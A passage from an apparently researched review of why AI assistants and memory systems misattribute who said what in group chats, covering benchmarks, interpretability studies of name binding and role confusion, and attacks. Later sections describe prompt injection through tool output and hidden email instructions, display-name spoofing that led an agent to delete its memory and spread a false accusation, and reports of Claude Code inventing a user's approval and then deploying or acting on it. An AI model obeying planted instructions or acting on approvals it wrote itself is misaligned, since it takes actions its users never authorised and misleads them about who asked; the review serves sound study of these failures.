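The compliance officer's question shows several ways a system can lose track of who said what. Mem0 had reduced other people's messages to a bare topic, "Phase is Risk: Formatting Inconsistencies". It didn't retrieve the officer's own message, and guessed the legal, risk and reporting teams. A-Mem found three posts by a colleague who wrote about the subject more often, and gave no answer. HippoRAG found similar requests from two other people and merged their lists, so its answer included the right teams along with several wrong ones.

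Both search methods found the original message. Hindsight had rewritten the message as a note, but the note still included the officer's identity, the request and the two teams, and Hindsight answered correctly. Rewriting is therefore safe in principle if the note keeps the statement with the person who made it.

Yang and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers in technology and finance, leaving out the questions with no answer. They called an error a retrieval failure if the system had not retrieved the supporting message, and a reasoning failure if it had. Retrieval failures were more common in every system, at 41% to 79% of all questions, compared with 7% to 24% for reasoning failures.

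The researchers conclude that memory systems discard structure and speakers before the answering model runs. The worked example supports that, but the percentages don't distinguish messages that the notes left out from messages that the search ranked too low. Keyword search also misses messages, even though it keeps every word, so better notes would solve only part of the problem.

Questions about people who use different terms for the same thing are an exception. An engineer may write "PPO", the name of a training method, where a manager writes "alignment". In nearly every case, systems answered fewer than 40% of these questions correctly even when they had retrieved the right message, because they didn't connect the two people's words.

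### Two reasons for caution

The researchers kept a question only if a search-based assistant failed it. When the assistant succeeded, a model rewrote the question to make it harder. A score of 46.0% therefore doesn't mean that an assistant would get more than half of ordinary questions wrong, just as MeetingProbe's failure rates don't describe ordinary meetings. The filter also removed questions that a search could easily answer. If anything, this should have hurt keyword search, which makes its strong result more notable.

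The other concern is that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote most of the notes, although the much stronger GPT-5 answered the questions. A stronger model might keep names that GPT-4o-mini dropped. *SPEAKERMEM-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6-luna, as a comparison for its own memory system. Keyword search scored 44.6% and 46.2%, while Mem0 scored 21.6% and 20.3%. HippoRAG scored 27% with either model, down from 39.7%.

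The old model therefore doesn't seem to explain Mem0's poor result. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the answering model changed along with the writer, which may be why HippoRAG did worse. The new test also left out Hindsight, the best system in the original test, so we don't know how much a newer model would help it.

### When one person's view replaces another's

Many memory systems were designed for one user talking to one assistant. If that user says "I live in Leeds" and later "I've moved to York", it makes sense to replace the first note with the second. In a group, two conflicting statements may come from two people who disagree, and both can still be current.

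Suppose a memory system keeps a single entry for the March launch and updates it whenever somebody writes something new. The table compares this system with one that keeps a separate entry for each person.

| New message | Single entry for the launch | New entry under the writer's name |
|---|---|---|
| Tom agrees if legal signs off | "Agreed, if legal signs off" | Tom agrees if legal signs off |
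| Lena has approved nothing yet | "Not approved" | Lena has approved nothing yet |
| Marcus writes that Lena said to go ahead | "Approved" | Marcus reports that Lena said to go ahead |

By the end, the single entry reads "Approved". It omits Tom's condition and Lena's refusal, and it doesn't show that the claim of approval came from Marcus. If a colleague asks whether legal agreed, the assistant will probably say yes, because it can't recover the deleted details by reasoning. With separate entries, the assistant can still see that Lena's only statement was that she had approved nothing.

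Yang and colleagues list overwriting as a common flaw of memory systems, but their results show that adding new statements beside outdated ones also fails. Mem0 does this without considering who made each statement, and they blame that for its score of 4.7% on changed decisions. If Lena does approve the launch on Thursday, a store with both of her statements but no names or dates can't show which one is current. A later statement should replace an earlier one as someone's current view only if the same person made both, and the system should keep the earlier one in case somebody asks what changed.

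Notes filed by person sometimes need two names. Marcus's message, for example, is about Lena. Filing it only under Lena as "said to go ahead" would record a supplier's claim as her own words, and a search for Lena's position might miss it if it were filed only under Marcus. Zheng and colleagues give each record separate fields for the person who supplied the information and the person it concerns.

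### Do other benchmarks agree?

In *SocialMemBench*, Owolabi (2026) measured attribution more directly, using invented chats among 43 groups of 4 to 30 friends, relatives and acquaintances. Some of the 1,031 questions ask who expressed a view when two members plausibly could have. The table gives the scores on those questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers, and a perfect score is 1.

| What the model received | Score for who said it |
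|---|---|
| Original messages found by search | 0.82 |
| Whole conversation | 0.75 |
| Notes filed by the person they describe | 0.78 |
| Graphiti's notes | 0.46 |
| LangMem's notes | 0.39 |
| Mem0's notes | 0.31 |
| Cognee's notes | 0.25 |

The same model did about twice as well with the original messages as with most of the notes, so information about who said what was lost before the model answered. To test this explanation, Owolabi built the system in the third row, which files facts by the person they describe. This brought the score close to that of a search through the original messages. Using GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini to write Graphiti's notes didn't raise its overall score, which is further evidence that an old model isn't the main problem.

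Graphiti also merges people with the same name into one entry, and its scores on several kinds of question fell sharply in groups of 15 or more. Another experimental system, which records who disagreed with a group's decision, scored 0.70 on questions about such decisions, compared with 0.57 to 0.62 for the four existing products.

Notes can work better than the original messages. When Zheng and colleagues ran the full SocialMemBench with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, A-Mem and HippoRAG got about 56% of the questions right, compared with 38% for the better of two searches through the original text. Mem0 got 14%. Accuracy depended heavily on the design of the memory system, and the best system differed between benchmarks.

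Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues*, went further by giving models the full history. Their benchmark, EverMemBench, follows 170 fictional employees through a year of chat, with about a million tokens for each of five projects. Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered 97.7% of questions that needed one fact, but only 26.5% of those that required tracing a person's work across several messages, such as finding the next task of whoever had finished an earlier one. When the researchers gave it just the relevant messages, it got 88.4% of these right. The model could usually work out who did what once it had the right messages, but it struggled to find them in such a long record.

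The more group chats an answer drew on, the worse the models did. Average accuracy across all setups was 54.5% for questions about one group, 33.6% for two and 19.7% for three. Hu and colleagues blame the difficulty of attribution across groups rather than the length of the record. They may be right, but questions about three groups also tend to need more steps, and the test doesn't separate the two effects. *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (2026) warns that each of the benchmark's three headline scores mixes different abilities, including, in one of them, imitating a person's writing style.

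Dates remained hard even when models were given only the relevant messages. The best model correctly answered 60% of the questions about how long something took, because colleagues had announced a task as finished before it was. To report when the launch was approved, an assistant has to distinguish Marcus's "go ahead" from Lena's own approval on Thursday.

Strong models did better with the full history than with memory systems, which give them notes instead. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 72.6% with the full history and 52% to 59% with four commercial memory products. GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker model, gained up to five points with two of the products and lost up to three with the other two. Notes can help a model that gets lost in a long record, but they leave out details that a better model would have used. Reading the full history requires processing about a million tokens per question, compared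 with 1,000 to 3,000 for the notes.

All three benchmarks use conversations written by language models, and none scores summaries. *GroupChat-Bench* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses human-written scripts from *Friends*, *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. Because models may have memorized these shows, the researchers renamed the characters, and in a harder version they swapped the characters' names. In that version, a model that relies on what it learned about Joey in training will credit his lines to the wrong person. Scripted dialogue has interruptions and crossed conversations, but no forwarded emails, shared mailboxes or quoted replies.

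## Why do language models lose track of who is speaking?

A language model reads a whole chat as one sequence of tokens, with the speakers' names mixed among the other words, so it can credit a statement to the wrong person even when every speaker label is correct.

Most of what we know about these failures comes from research on simpler tasks than summarizing a group chat, such as connecting names with facts in short texts, or telling a user's words from a tool's output or the model's own words.

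### Protected tags and ordinary names

Software called a chat template turns a conversation into a sequence of tokens. In many models, it marks the start and end of each message with special tokens and puts the role, such as "user" or "tool", right after the start token. Nobody can type a special token, because if the same characters appear in a message or web page, the software splits them into ordinary tokens.

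In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out that this makes the role of any passage easy to find in principle. The model only has to look back to the most recent special token and read the role after it. They prove that a very small two-layer network could follow this rule.

Special tokens enclose a pasted chat as a whole but don't mark who wrote each message within it. In a chat that includes Lena and Marcus, a line starting with "Lena:" could be her message, Marcus's quotation of it, or something Marcus made up. The model has to infer which it is from the layout and the surrounding words.

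### How a model connects a name with a fact

Researchers call the connection between a name and the facts that go with it a binding. Feng and Steinhardt studied bindings with short texts in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). In one example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city Bob lives in. The model can't have learned the answer in training, so it has to store the pairing in its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each token.

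They found that the model gives both members of a pair a matching internal marker, or binding ID, and adds it to the rest of the activation:

- Alice: *f*(Alice) + *b*(0)
- France: *g*(France) + *c*(0)
- Bob: *f*(Bob) + *b*(1)
- Thailand: *g*(Thailand) + *c*(1)

Here *f* and *g* represent the name and the country, while *b* and *c* represent the ID. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose ID matches his.

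Feng and Steinhardt tested this by changing the IDs without changing the text. For example, adding *b*(1) − *b*(0) to Alice's activation and subtracting it from Bob's swaps their IDs. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer the text supports.

| IDs swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The two names | 0% | 1% |
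| The two countries | 0% | 3% |
| Both names and countries | 97% | 99% |

Swapping only the names' IDs made the model give each person the other's city. Swapping the countries' IDs as well restored the right answers, because each name matched its own country again. Adding random numbers instead had almost no effect.

Feng and Steinhardt found that all sufficiently large models in the two families they tested used binding IDs, internal markers that link a name to the facts about it. Larger models used them more reliably. Binding IDs aren't the only mechanism, since a model used a different one for a question-answering task. Models also had more trouble telling two IDs apart when the IDs were similar. If a model uses the same mechanism for a chat, it could credit Tom's statement to Lena because their IDs are too similar, even though it has read both names correctly.

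### Bindings in long lists

Those experiments used only a few pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 and found that models retrieve a bound item in three ways. Suppose a text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. To answer a question about Pete, a model can:

- use position, by working out that Pete is in the third pair and taking the drink or food from there;
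- use the word in the question, by finding the item bound to "Pete";
- follow a direct pointer to the answer, "pie", which it set up earlier.

The researchers call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Normally all three give the same answer, so the researchers used a second text to separate them. It pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. They copied the activations from just before its answer into a run on the original text. The positional mechanism then gives "jam", from the original text's second pair. The lexical one gives "ale", which the original text pairs with Ann, and the reflexive one gives "pie".

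With 20 groups, position largely determined the model's answer at the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right position, as if the model tracked position only approximately.

The researchers summarized the process in a formula that scores each group *i* as the possible source of the answer:

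score(*i*) = *w*₁ × *N*(*i*; *p*, σ²) + *w*₂ × [*i* = *l*] + *w*₃ × [*i* = *r*]

The first term is a bell curve centred on *p*, the position that the positional mechanism points to. Its width, σ, is greatest around the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 for the group that the lexical mechanism (*l*) or the reflexive mechanism (*r*) points to, and 0 for all others. The weights *w* set how much each mechanism counts. The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual predictions, where 1 means identical. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely.

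The bindings weakened further when the researchers put filler text between groups, up to 500 tokens at a time. With 10,000 tokens of filler in total, information about position almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical mechanism also had less effect.

A long thread also has many people, many statements and a lot of text in between. If models link speakers to statements the way they link items in the lists, misattributions should be most common in the middle of the thread, and the wrong name should often belong to someone who wrote just before or after. Nobody appears to have checked this in summaries. The experiments show how a model finds an answer after researchers alter its activations, so they don't measure how often it makes mistakes without that intervention.

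### When two people share a sentence

Even some short sentences are difficult for language models. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave models the text "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." and tested whether they could identify who prepared or consumed what. A model has to connect the word "food" with both Alice, who prepares it, and Bob, who consumes it.

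Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and much larger models often failed too. A model could reach 75% accuracy by connecting each word with only one person and guessing the rest, so that score isn't evidence of success. When the researchers gave each person a separate sentence, most models were almost perfect. The newest models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could usually handle the shared sentence too.

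An older assistant could easily misread a line in meeting notes such as "Priya proposed and Lena rejected the March date" and report that Lena proposed the date.

Bogdan and Lindsey also found that a model can hold relevant information without using it to answer a question. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters in a row and trained probes to read each character's traits from the model's activations. While the model was processing one character, the probes could also read the previous character's traits, which the model stored in a different form. Altering this second copy didn't change the model's answers to simple questions such as "who is tall?", but the model did use it for other questions, such as who came next in the list.

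*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) looked for information that models held but didn't use when they answered wrongly. The 16 small and medium-sized models were each given eight names, each paired with a task, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one name. In the 14 models that made enough mistakes to study, a probe recovered the right task for about 32% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight tasks at random.

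So in some cases the model has the right pairing but doesn't use it. In eight models, pushing the activations towards the probe's reading raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, which suggests that the information was usable. But for most wrong answers, the probe didn't find the right task either. The best model, Qwen2.5-14B, answered 98% of the questions correctly, so we can't infer much from this test about how often a current assistant would fail.

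People with the same name cause a different problem. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks such as sending email and moving calendar events. The agents always chose the right tool, but when two people were called Alex, they sometimes emailed the wrong one. Similarly, a model that correctly connects a statement with the name "Alex" may still connect the name with the wrong person.

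### Style against role tags

A model has to keep track of roles as well as keep names apart. Bogdan and Lindsey studied conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. They found that where the model stored earlier information in its activations depended on whose turn it was, with no fixed place for everything the user had said.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured more directly which role a model associates with a passage. In ordinary conversations, role and style go together. For example, user messages contain questions and requests, while tool output often contains raw data. A probe trained on such conversations could learn to recognize style and ignore the role tags.

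To avoid this, they took ordinary web text and wrapped each passage in five role tags in turn: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning. The reasoning tag marks the working that many models write before an answer. Because the words were the same each time, the probe could learn only how the tags changed the activations. For any token, it then gave a probability for each role.

The researchers first tested the probe on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the assistant's replies. When they removed all the tags, the probability for the reasoning was still 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, it was 85%, and the probe assigned the reasoning only a 2% probability of being the user's text.

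The researchers then put user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. In four models, the probes still gave the text a 76% to 88% probability of coming from the user. The probability of "tool", the correct role, was never above 20%. The researchers conclude that style and tags affect the same internal signal, and that style has the stronger effect when the two indicate different roles.

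This is good evidence that the tag has little effect on that signal. It is weaker evidence that the model has lost track of the tag altogether, since a model could store the true role in a form these probes don't detect. But Ye and colleagues found that the probe readings predicted how the models behaved when text imitated another role, so the signal matters in practice. All four were open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may differ.

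### Asking a model who sent a message

Edelman and colleagues used a test called "Who Said What", which needs no access to a model's activations. They gave a model a conversation, chose a phrase that appeared in it only once, and asked whether the message containing that phrase was a tool result. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No".

The test has two conditions. In the first, the researchers make the content misleading by merging several consecutive messages from a real conversation into one, without the tags that separated them. A tool result might then contain a sentence that a user originally wrote. If the model relies on content to identify the source, it will answer that the sentence didn't come from a tool.

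In the second, the formatting is misleading. The researchers fill every message with random web text so that its style doesn't indicate who sent it. They then add ordinary characters that imitate the special tokens and role names around a message. They try several imitations on each model and report the one that works best.

Models differed in which condition caused more errors. Gemini 3.6 Flash hardly ever made mistakes with misleading content, but it did with misleading formatting. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with misleading formatting. In a related test, Qwen3.5-27B answered every question about ordinary conversations correctly but got every question wrong in both misleading conditions.

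Edelman and colleagues attribute this confusion to the training data. In normal conversations, the content, the formatting and the real role tags all indicate the same role. A model can do well in training by relying on any of these cues, so training does little to make it favor the real tags. Their experiments with small models and with fine-tuning support this explanation.

The misleading-content condition may make models look more confused than they are. If a tool result contains a forwarded email, the model is asked which message contains the words, but it might answer with who originally wrote them. Readers of a summary often want to know the original writer. The results also changed with the wording of the question. The researchers warn against reading much into the apparent trade-off between the two kinds of mistake.

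### Does style always win?

Ye and colleagues describe style as the dominant cue, while Edelman and colleagues describe a mixture of cues that varies between models. The two accounts differ partly in emphasis. Ye and colleagues also found that a plain statement of where a text came from can change the role a model associates with it, so they don't claim that style is the only cue.

They also measured different things in different models. A probe reads a model's activations while it processes text, and a yes-or-no question tests the answer the model gives afterwards. A model could have a misleading internal signal and still answer correctly by looking back at the tag.

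Misleading content hardly affected Gemini 3.6 Flash, which counts against a general rule that style overrides other cues. The evidence better fits a mixture of cues that differs between models. Both teams agree on the more important point that models often don't rely on the one cue that can't be faked.

### When Claude Code answered its own questions

In January 2026, the programmer Gareth Dwyer described two strange mistakes by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*. Dwyer (2026) reports that he had asked for the five worst typos or errors in a draft article. Claude Code listed five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft with the errors still in it. When Dwyer questioned this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

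In the other case, a search for cheap flights, Claude Code asked whether it should retry the missing routes, then answered its own question, saying that was enough. It added, as if it were Dwyer, that he would check the remaining flights himself.

Dwyer's *Claude mixes up who said what* (April 2026) added cases from other people. In one, Claude wrote an instruction to shut down a rented computer and later said the user had given it. In another, Claude asked whether to save its progress in a project, then treated its own reply as the user's approval.

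Dwyer first blamed the harness, the software that passes messages between the user, the model and its tools. He thought it was labelling the model's internal messages as the user's in the model's input, which would explain why the model attributed them to Dwyer so confidently.

Readers disagreed, and Dwyer updated the article to include their doubts. People had reported similar problems with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. The problem also seemed to appear when conversations were close to the maximum length the model could handle.

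Other reports suggest that the model itself can write the false message. Young wrote on the forum LessWrong that Claude Code, while checking on long-running experiments without supervision, sometimes wrote a message beginning with "Human:" and then followed the instructions in it. A user of Cursor, another coding tool, reported a similar problem in a post titled *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*. A Claude model had produced a dated message choosing option B, then acted as if the user had sent it. Cursor runs the model through different software, so a bug in Claude Code alone can't explain that case.

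In these cases, the model or the software produced text that looked like a user's message, and the model then treated it as one. The research on roles helps explain why the model misattributed the text. "Please deploy" sounds like a user's instruction, so a model that relies on style could attribute it to the user even if the tag said "assistant". Producing the text in the first place is a different mistake. If the model produced it, the model was writing the user's next message instead of waiting for it.

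A software fault could be the cause. Anthropic has traced other complaints about Claude Code, including forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, to a bug that kept removing the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. Settling the dispute over a particular case would require the exact input the model received, including its role tags. If the false message had an assistant tag, the model misread it, but if it had a user tag, someone would still have to find out whether the software or the model had added that tag.

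These reports show that a model can misattribute a statement in a conversation with only one human participant, and then insist that it is right. They are individual reports, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

### From roles to people

The evidence about roles applies only indirectly to the people in a chat. A model sees the same few roles throughout training, so it can learn what a typical user or tool sounds like, but it usually has no examples of Lena's writing before the thread. If Lena, Tom and Priya write in similar ways, their style is unlikely to make the model confuse them. But no special tokens mark their names, and the model may attribute a remark about legal approval to Lena because of its subject, even when Tom wrote it.

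The closest study of human speakers is *Voices as Handles* (Xu, Zheng and Harwath, 2026). It introduces a test called SpeakerBind, in which 2 to 10 people talk separately to the same assistant. The test then mixes these conversations into one history, typically of well over 100 turns. Several people talk about the same subjects but give different facts. One person may have taken up pottery and another photography, so a question such as "What hobbies did I practice?" has a different answer for each.

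They tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with written speaker labels and with voice markers, which are numbers computed from a recording of each turn. They also removed the markers, or replaced the markers on the turns containing the answer with other people's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on SpeakerBind and on an existing set of questions about recorded meetings.

| How the speakers were marked | SpeakerBind | Recorded meetings |
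|---|---|---|
| Correct written labels | 71.9 | 84.4 |
| Correct voice markers | 70.4 | 83.7 |
| No markers | 24.2 | 81.8 |
| Wrong voice markers on the turns that matter | 3.0 | 66.8 |

Even with correct labels, the model got more than a quarter of the SpeakerBind questions wrong. It did worst, at 56.9%, when it had to collect several facts about one person. Some of those answers may have left facts out rather than mixing people up, and a larger model would probably do better.

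In the meeting results, the model did almost as well without markers as with correct ones, so the words alone were enough to answer most of the questions. Yet wrong markers lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with no markers, when they should have done little harm if the model relied mainly on the words. This suggests that a speaker marker can outweigh content, at least in this model. But Xu and colleagues had trained the voice markers specifically to help the model tell speakers apart, so written names might have less influence.

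SpeakerBind can't show whether style would outweigh a name, because language models wrote all its conversations from templates and the researchers deliberately avoided clues to who was speaking, which are common in real meetings. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-terra 120 dialogues without speaker labels, it guessed the number of participants exactly in 34% of them and to within one in 72%.

An experiment could connect the two lines of research by using group chats in which people have different jobs and writing styles. As in the name-swap test, researchers would change the names throughout the record, this time attributing each message to each participant in turn. Lena's careful remark about legal approval would appear under her own name in one version, under Tom's in another, and with no name in a third. Researchers would give the model the whole chat as one user message.

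The model would then write a summary and answer questions such as "Did Tom write the message containing these words?" If it credited the remark to Lena when the label said Tom, the remark's content or style would have influenced it more than the label. The version without names would show how strongly the words alone suggested Lena. Moving the remark from the start of a long thread to the middle would test whether the link between name and remark weakens there, as such links do in lists.

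The same models would also be tested on roles, using "Who Said What". If the models that follow style over role tags also follow style over names, the research on roles would be a useful guide to errors in summaries. If the two results were unrelated, telling people apart would probably depend on something else, such as binding.

Researchers could also train a probe on identical sentences placed under different names, as Ye and colleagues did with role tags. Suppose the model attributes a message labeled "Tom" to Lena in its summary. If the probe's output is "Tom", the model has the right name available and fails to use it. If the output is "Lena", the mistake happens earlier, while the model is reading the chat.

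## Can someone make an assistant credit their words to another person?

Someone can make an assistant credit their words to another person, but only by making something in the record false: the name on an account, a claim or quotation inside a genuine message, or a voice. Researchers have fooled working assistants with false names and misleading text. The evidence on voices is more limited.

| What is false | In the March thread | What a summary can faithfully say |
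|---|---|---|
| The name | Marcus changes his display name to "Lena" and approves the launch | "Lena approved", unless the software also passes on account identifiers |
| A claim or quotation | Marcus writes under his own name that Lena approved | "Marcus wrote that Lena approved" |
| The voice | Someone imitates Lena on a call and approves the launch | "Lena approved", if the software matched the voice to her |

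If Marcus writes under his own name that Lena approved, an honest summary must say "Marcus wrote that Lena approved", whether he is lying, mistaken or correct. If the summary says only "Lena approved", the assistant has credited Marcus's words to Lena.

A made-up quotation is harder to handle. Suppose Marcus pastes in an email that he says came from Lena, with her name and a date. Software that follows quotation marks carefully, as it should for ordinary replies, will credit the text to Lena, even though Marcus supplied her name along with the text. Unless the same email also exists under Lena's account, the software can accurately report only that Marcus quoted an email he said was from her.

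### Copied names

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of AI agents. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own virtual machines. One of them, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and answered to its owner, Chris.

In the eighth case, a researcher who wasn't the owner asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord gives each account a user ID that stays the same when the display name changes. Ash noticed that the ID didn't match the new name and refused again.

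The researcher next opened a new private channel under the same borrowed name. Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and it relied on the name and the tone of the messages. It deleted the files that held its memory, character and records of past conversations. The researcher could also rename Ash and reassign administrative access.

So Ash could check an identifier only where it had earlier messages to compare it with. The researchers suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's permanent instructions, so that the agent could check a sender's ID against it in every channel. A summarizer that handles each thread separately could have the same weakness if it knows colleagues only by their display names.

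In a later case, a researcher again posed as Chris and told Ash that a certain person was trying to harm Chris. Ash emailed the false accusation to all its contacts, and within minutes several people were asking about it. Ash had mistaken the researcher for Chris, and the recipients got the claim from Ash, so nothing they saw identified the researcher as its source.

These cases involve one agent and one model, and the researchers were looking for failures. The researchers also describe attacks that failed, including one in which an agent refused to help forge email. The study shows that copying a person's name can be enough to make an agent credit words to that person, but it doesn't report how often this works.

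The messaging software can also show people the wrong name. In *Exploiting Microsoft Teams*, Charikov and Vanunu (2025) describe four flaws they reported to Microsoft in March 2024.

| What an attacker could do | When Microsoft fixed it |
|---|---|
| Change a sent message without the "Edited" label appearing | May 2024 |
| Change the name shown for a private chat | July 2024 |
| Put a false sender's name on a notification | September 2024 |
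| Show a false caller's name in audio and video calls | October 2025 |

The tests covered what people see, not AI summaries. Whether a summary would have repeated a false name depends on what the assistant read. Teams stores a permanent identifier for each user as well as a display name, and an assistant that used the identifier might have avoided repeating it.

An identifier doesn't help against an untraced edit, which can change what an earlier "yes" agreed to while leaving every sender label correct.

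A shared document can create the same problem. Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added new rules, including a list of banned members. Ash gave these additions the same authority as the agreed text it had helped write, and removed people from the server.

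### Claims about who is speaking

Someone can also tell the assistant that they are somebody else. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) tried this with five models by claiming to be one of the people who had built them. All five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked each model to write a test that would tell a real developer from an ordinary user, and to judge the answers.

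| Model | Response to the request for a test | Verdict on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused to write one | Can't verify |
| ChatGPT | Wrote one | Can't verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Wrote one | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Wrote one | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Wrote one | Accepted as a developer |

The answers came from public documentation and general engineering knowledge. ChatGPT pointed out that such answers could show knowledge but not identity. Qwen and Mistral had also started from the position that they couldn't verify anyone from a conversation. Both abandoned it after grading a test whose answers they couldn't check, and Qwen then welcomed the user back to the team.

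The false identity didn't bring any new access. When asked, Qwen and Mistral replied that the "verified" label didn't change what they would reveal or do. Llama claimed to see details of its own computer system, some of which didn't match the machine it was running on, but still refused to give out server names and passwords. The evidence for Qwen and Mistral is their own account of their permissions, which is weaker than watching them handle real tools.

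The wrong verdict alone is enough to harm a written record. If an assistant summarizes that conversation as "A member of the development team asked about the training data", it credits a stranger's question to a company insider. A memory system could then store that description and repeat it in later conversations, where no one would see the test behind it.

### Text that passes for the user's request

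If an assistant mistakes a passage in an email for a request from the user, it credits a stranger's words to the user and may act on them.

Edelman and colleagues measured this using AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. For each model, they drew more than a hundred random pairs of tasks. In the control condition, the user asked for the first task and then the second. In the other condition, the user asked only for the first, and the researchers disguised the second request as a user message and planted it in data returned by a tool. The table shows how often each model carried out the second task.

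| Model | The user asked | Planted request | Planted as a share of real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

Some of the second tasks are plainly harmful, such as forwarding a security code to a stranger, and models often refuse these even when the user asks. The last column is therefore the important one, because it compares how often each model followed planted requests with how often it followed real ones. Sonnet 5 followed more planted requests than Opus 5, but only two thirds as often as it followed real ones. Opus 5 followed both about equally often, and its rate for planted requests was lower because it refused more requests of both kinds. Its figure of 104% is within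 the margin of error, so it probably doesn't favor planted requests over its user's.

The test favored attackers by letting them insert any text into a tool's output and passing every character to the model unaltered. Many real tools do alter characters. With AgentDojo's normal formatting, GPT-5.4 still followed planted requests 87% as often as real ones, but the attack failed on Opus 5. With a different output format, which also neutralized some characters, the ratios were 83% for GPT-5.4 and 84% for Opus 5. These restrictions made the attack less effective, but how much depended on the formatting.

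They also built a simpler test in which the user's task and the planted one came from the same pool. Five of the six models carried out the planted task more than 98% of the time, and the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 72.5% of the time. On AgentDojo, however, Gemini was among the easiest models to fool.

All these results concern impersonation of the user, so we can't infer from them how often a model would credit Marcus's words to Lena within a thread.

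### Email summaries that the sender altered

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) described a flaw in Google Gemini's email summaries. A sender could include instructions that the recipient couldn't see but the model could read. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini followed those instructions and added a security warning that looked as if it came from Google.

The false credit here goes to Google, the assistant's maker, rather than to a colleague. A summary normally reports what an email says, and anything in it without a named source appears to be the assistant's own advice. The sender's words seemed to carry Google's authority because the summary didn't say who wrote them.

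Google said it had no evidence of real attacks using the method, and that some protections were in place or on their way, Tom's Guide reported. According to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025), Google also said it had updated its models to recognize such instructions and block phishing links.

A similar problem turned up in Microsoft's Copilot. The security company Permiso asked Copilot to summarize an email in three ways, including through Outlook's "Summarize" button and the chat pane beside it, and found that its behavior varied. A test of one method is therefore weak evidence of how Copilot will behave with another. The flaw received an official identifier in March 2026 and a severity score of 7.1 out of 10, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026). In July, Microsoft (2026) began quarantining emails that its filters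 identify with high confidence as attempts to manipulate an AI assistant.

The most informative experiment comes from Forcepoint, another security company. After deciding what to count, it had an email summarizer process a clean email and an altered version ten times each.

| The summary contained | Clean email | Altered email |
|---|---|---|
| The person named in the clean version's summaries | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
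| The original deadline | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The planted sum of money | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The planted date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The clean version always produced the right name and deadline, so the alteration must have caused them to disappear. But ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true success rate of about 70%, and all ten involved the same email. Forcepoint and Permiso also sell security products, so they have more reason to publish attacks that work than attacks that fail.

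### Imitated voices

In a recorded meeting, a voice can identify the speaker. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of voice assistant security, points out that hearing speech correctly doesn't establish who spoke, whom they were addressing or whether the assistant should act on it.

The speaker identification tests described earlier used people speaking as themselves, so their error rates show how often software confuses two speakers, not how often it would accept a cloned voice. A lower threshold for a match helps the software recognize Lena when she has a cold or a bad microphone, but it also makes the software accept more imitations of her.

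An impostor may not need to fake a voice. The false caller's Teams name stayed on screen during the call. If a notetaker had taken its speaker names from the call software, it could have put that name beside everything the caller said.

### Speaking for the notes

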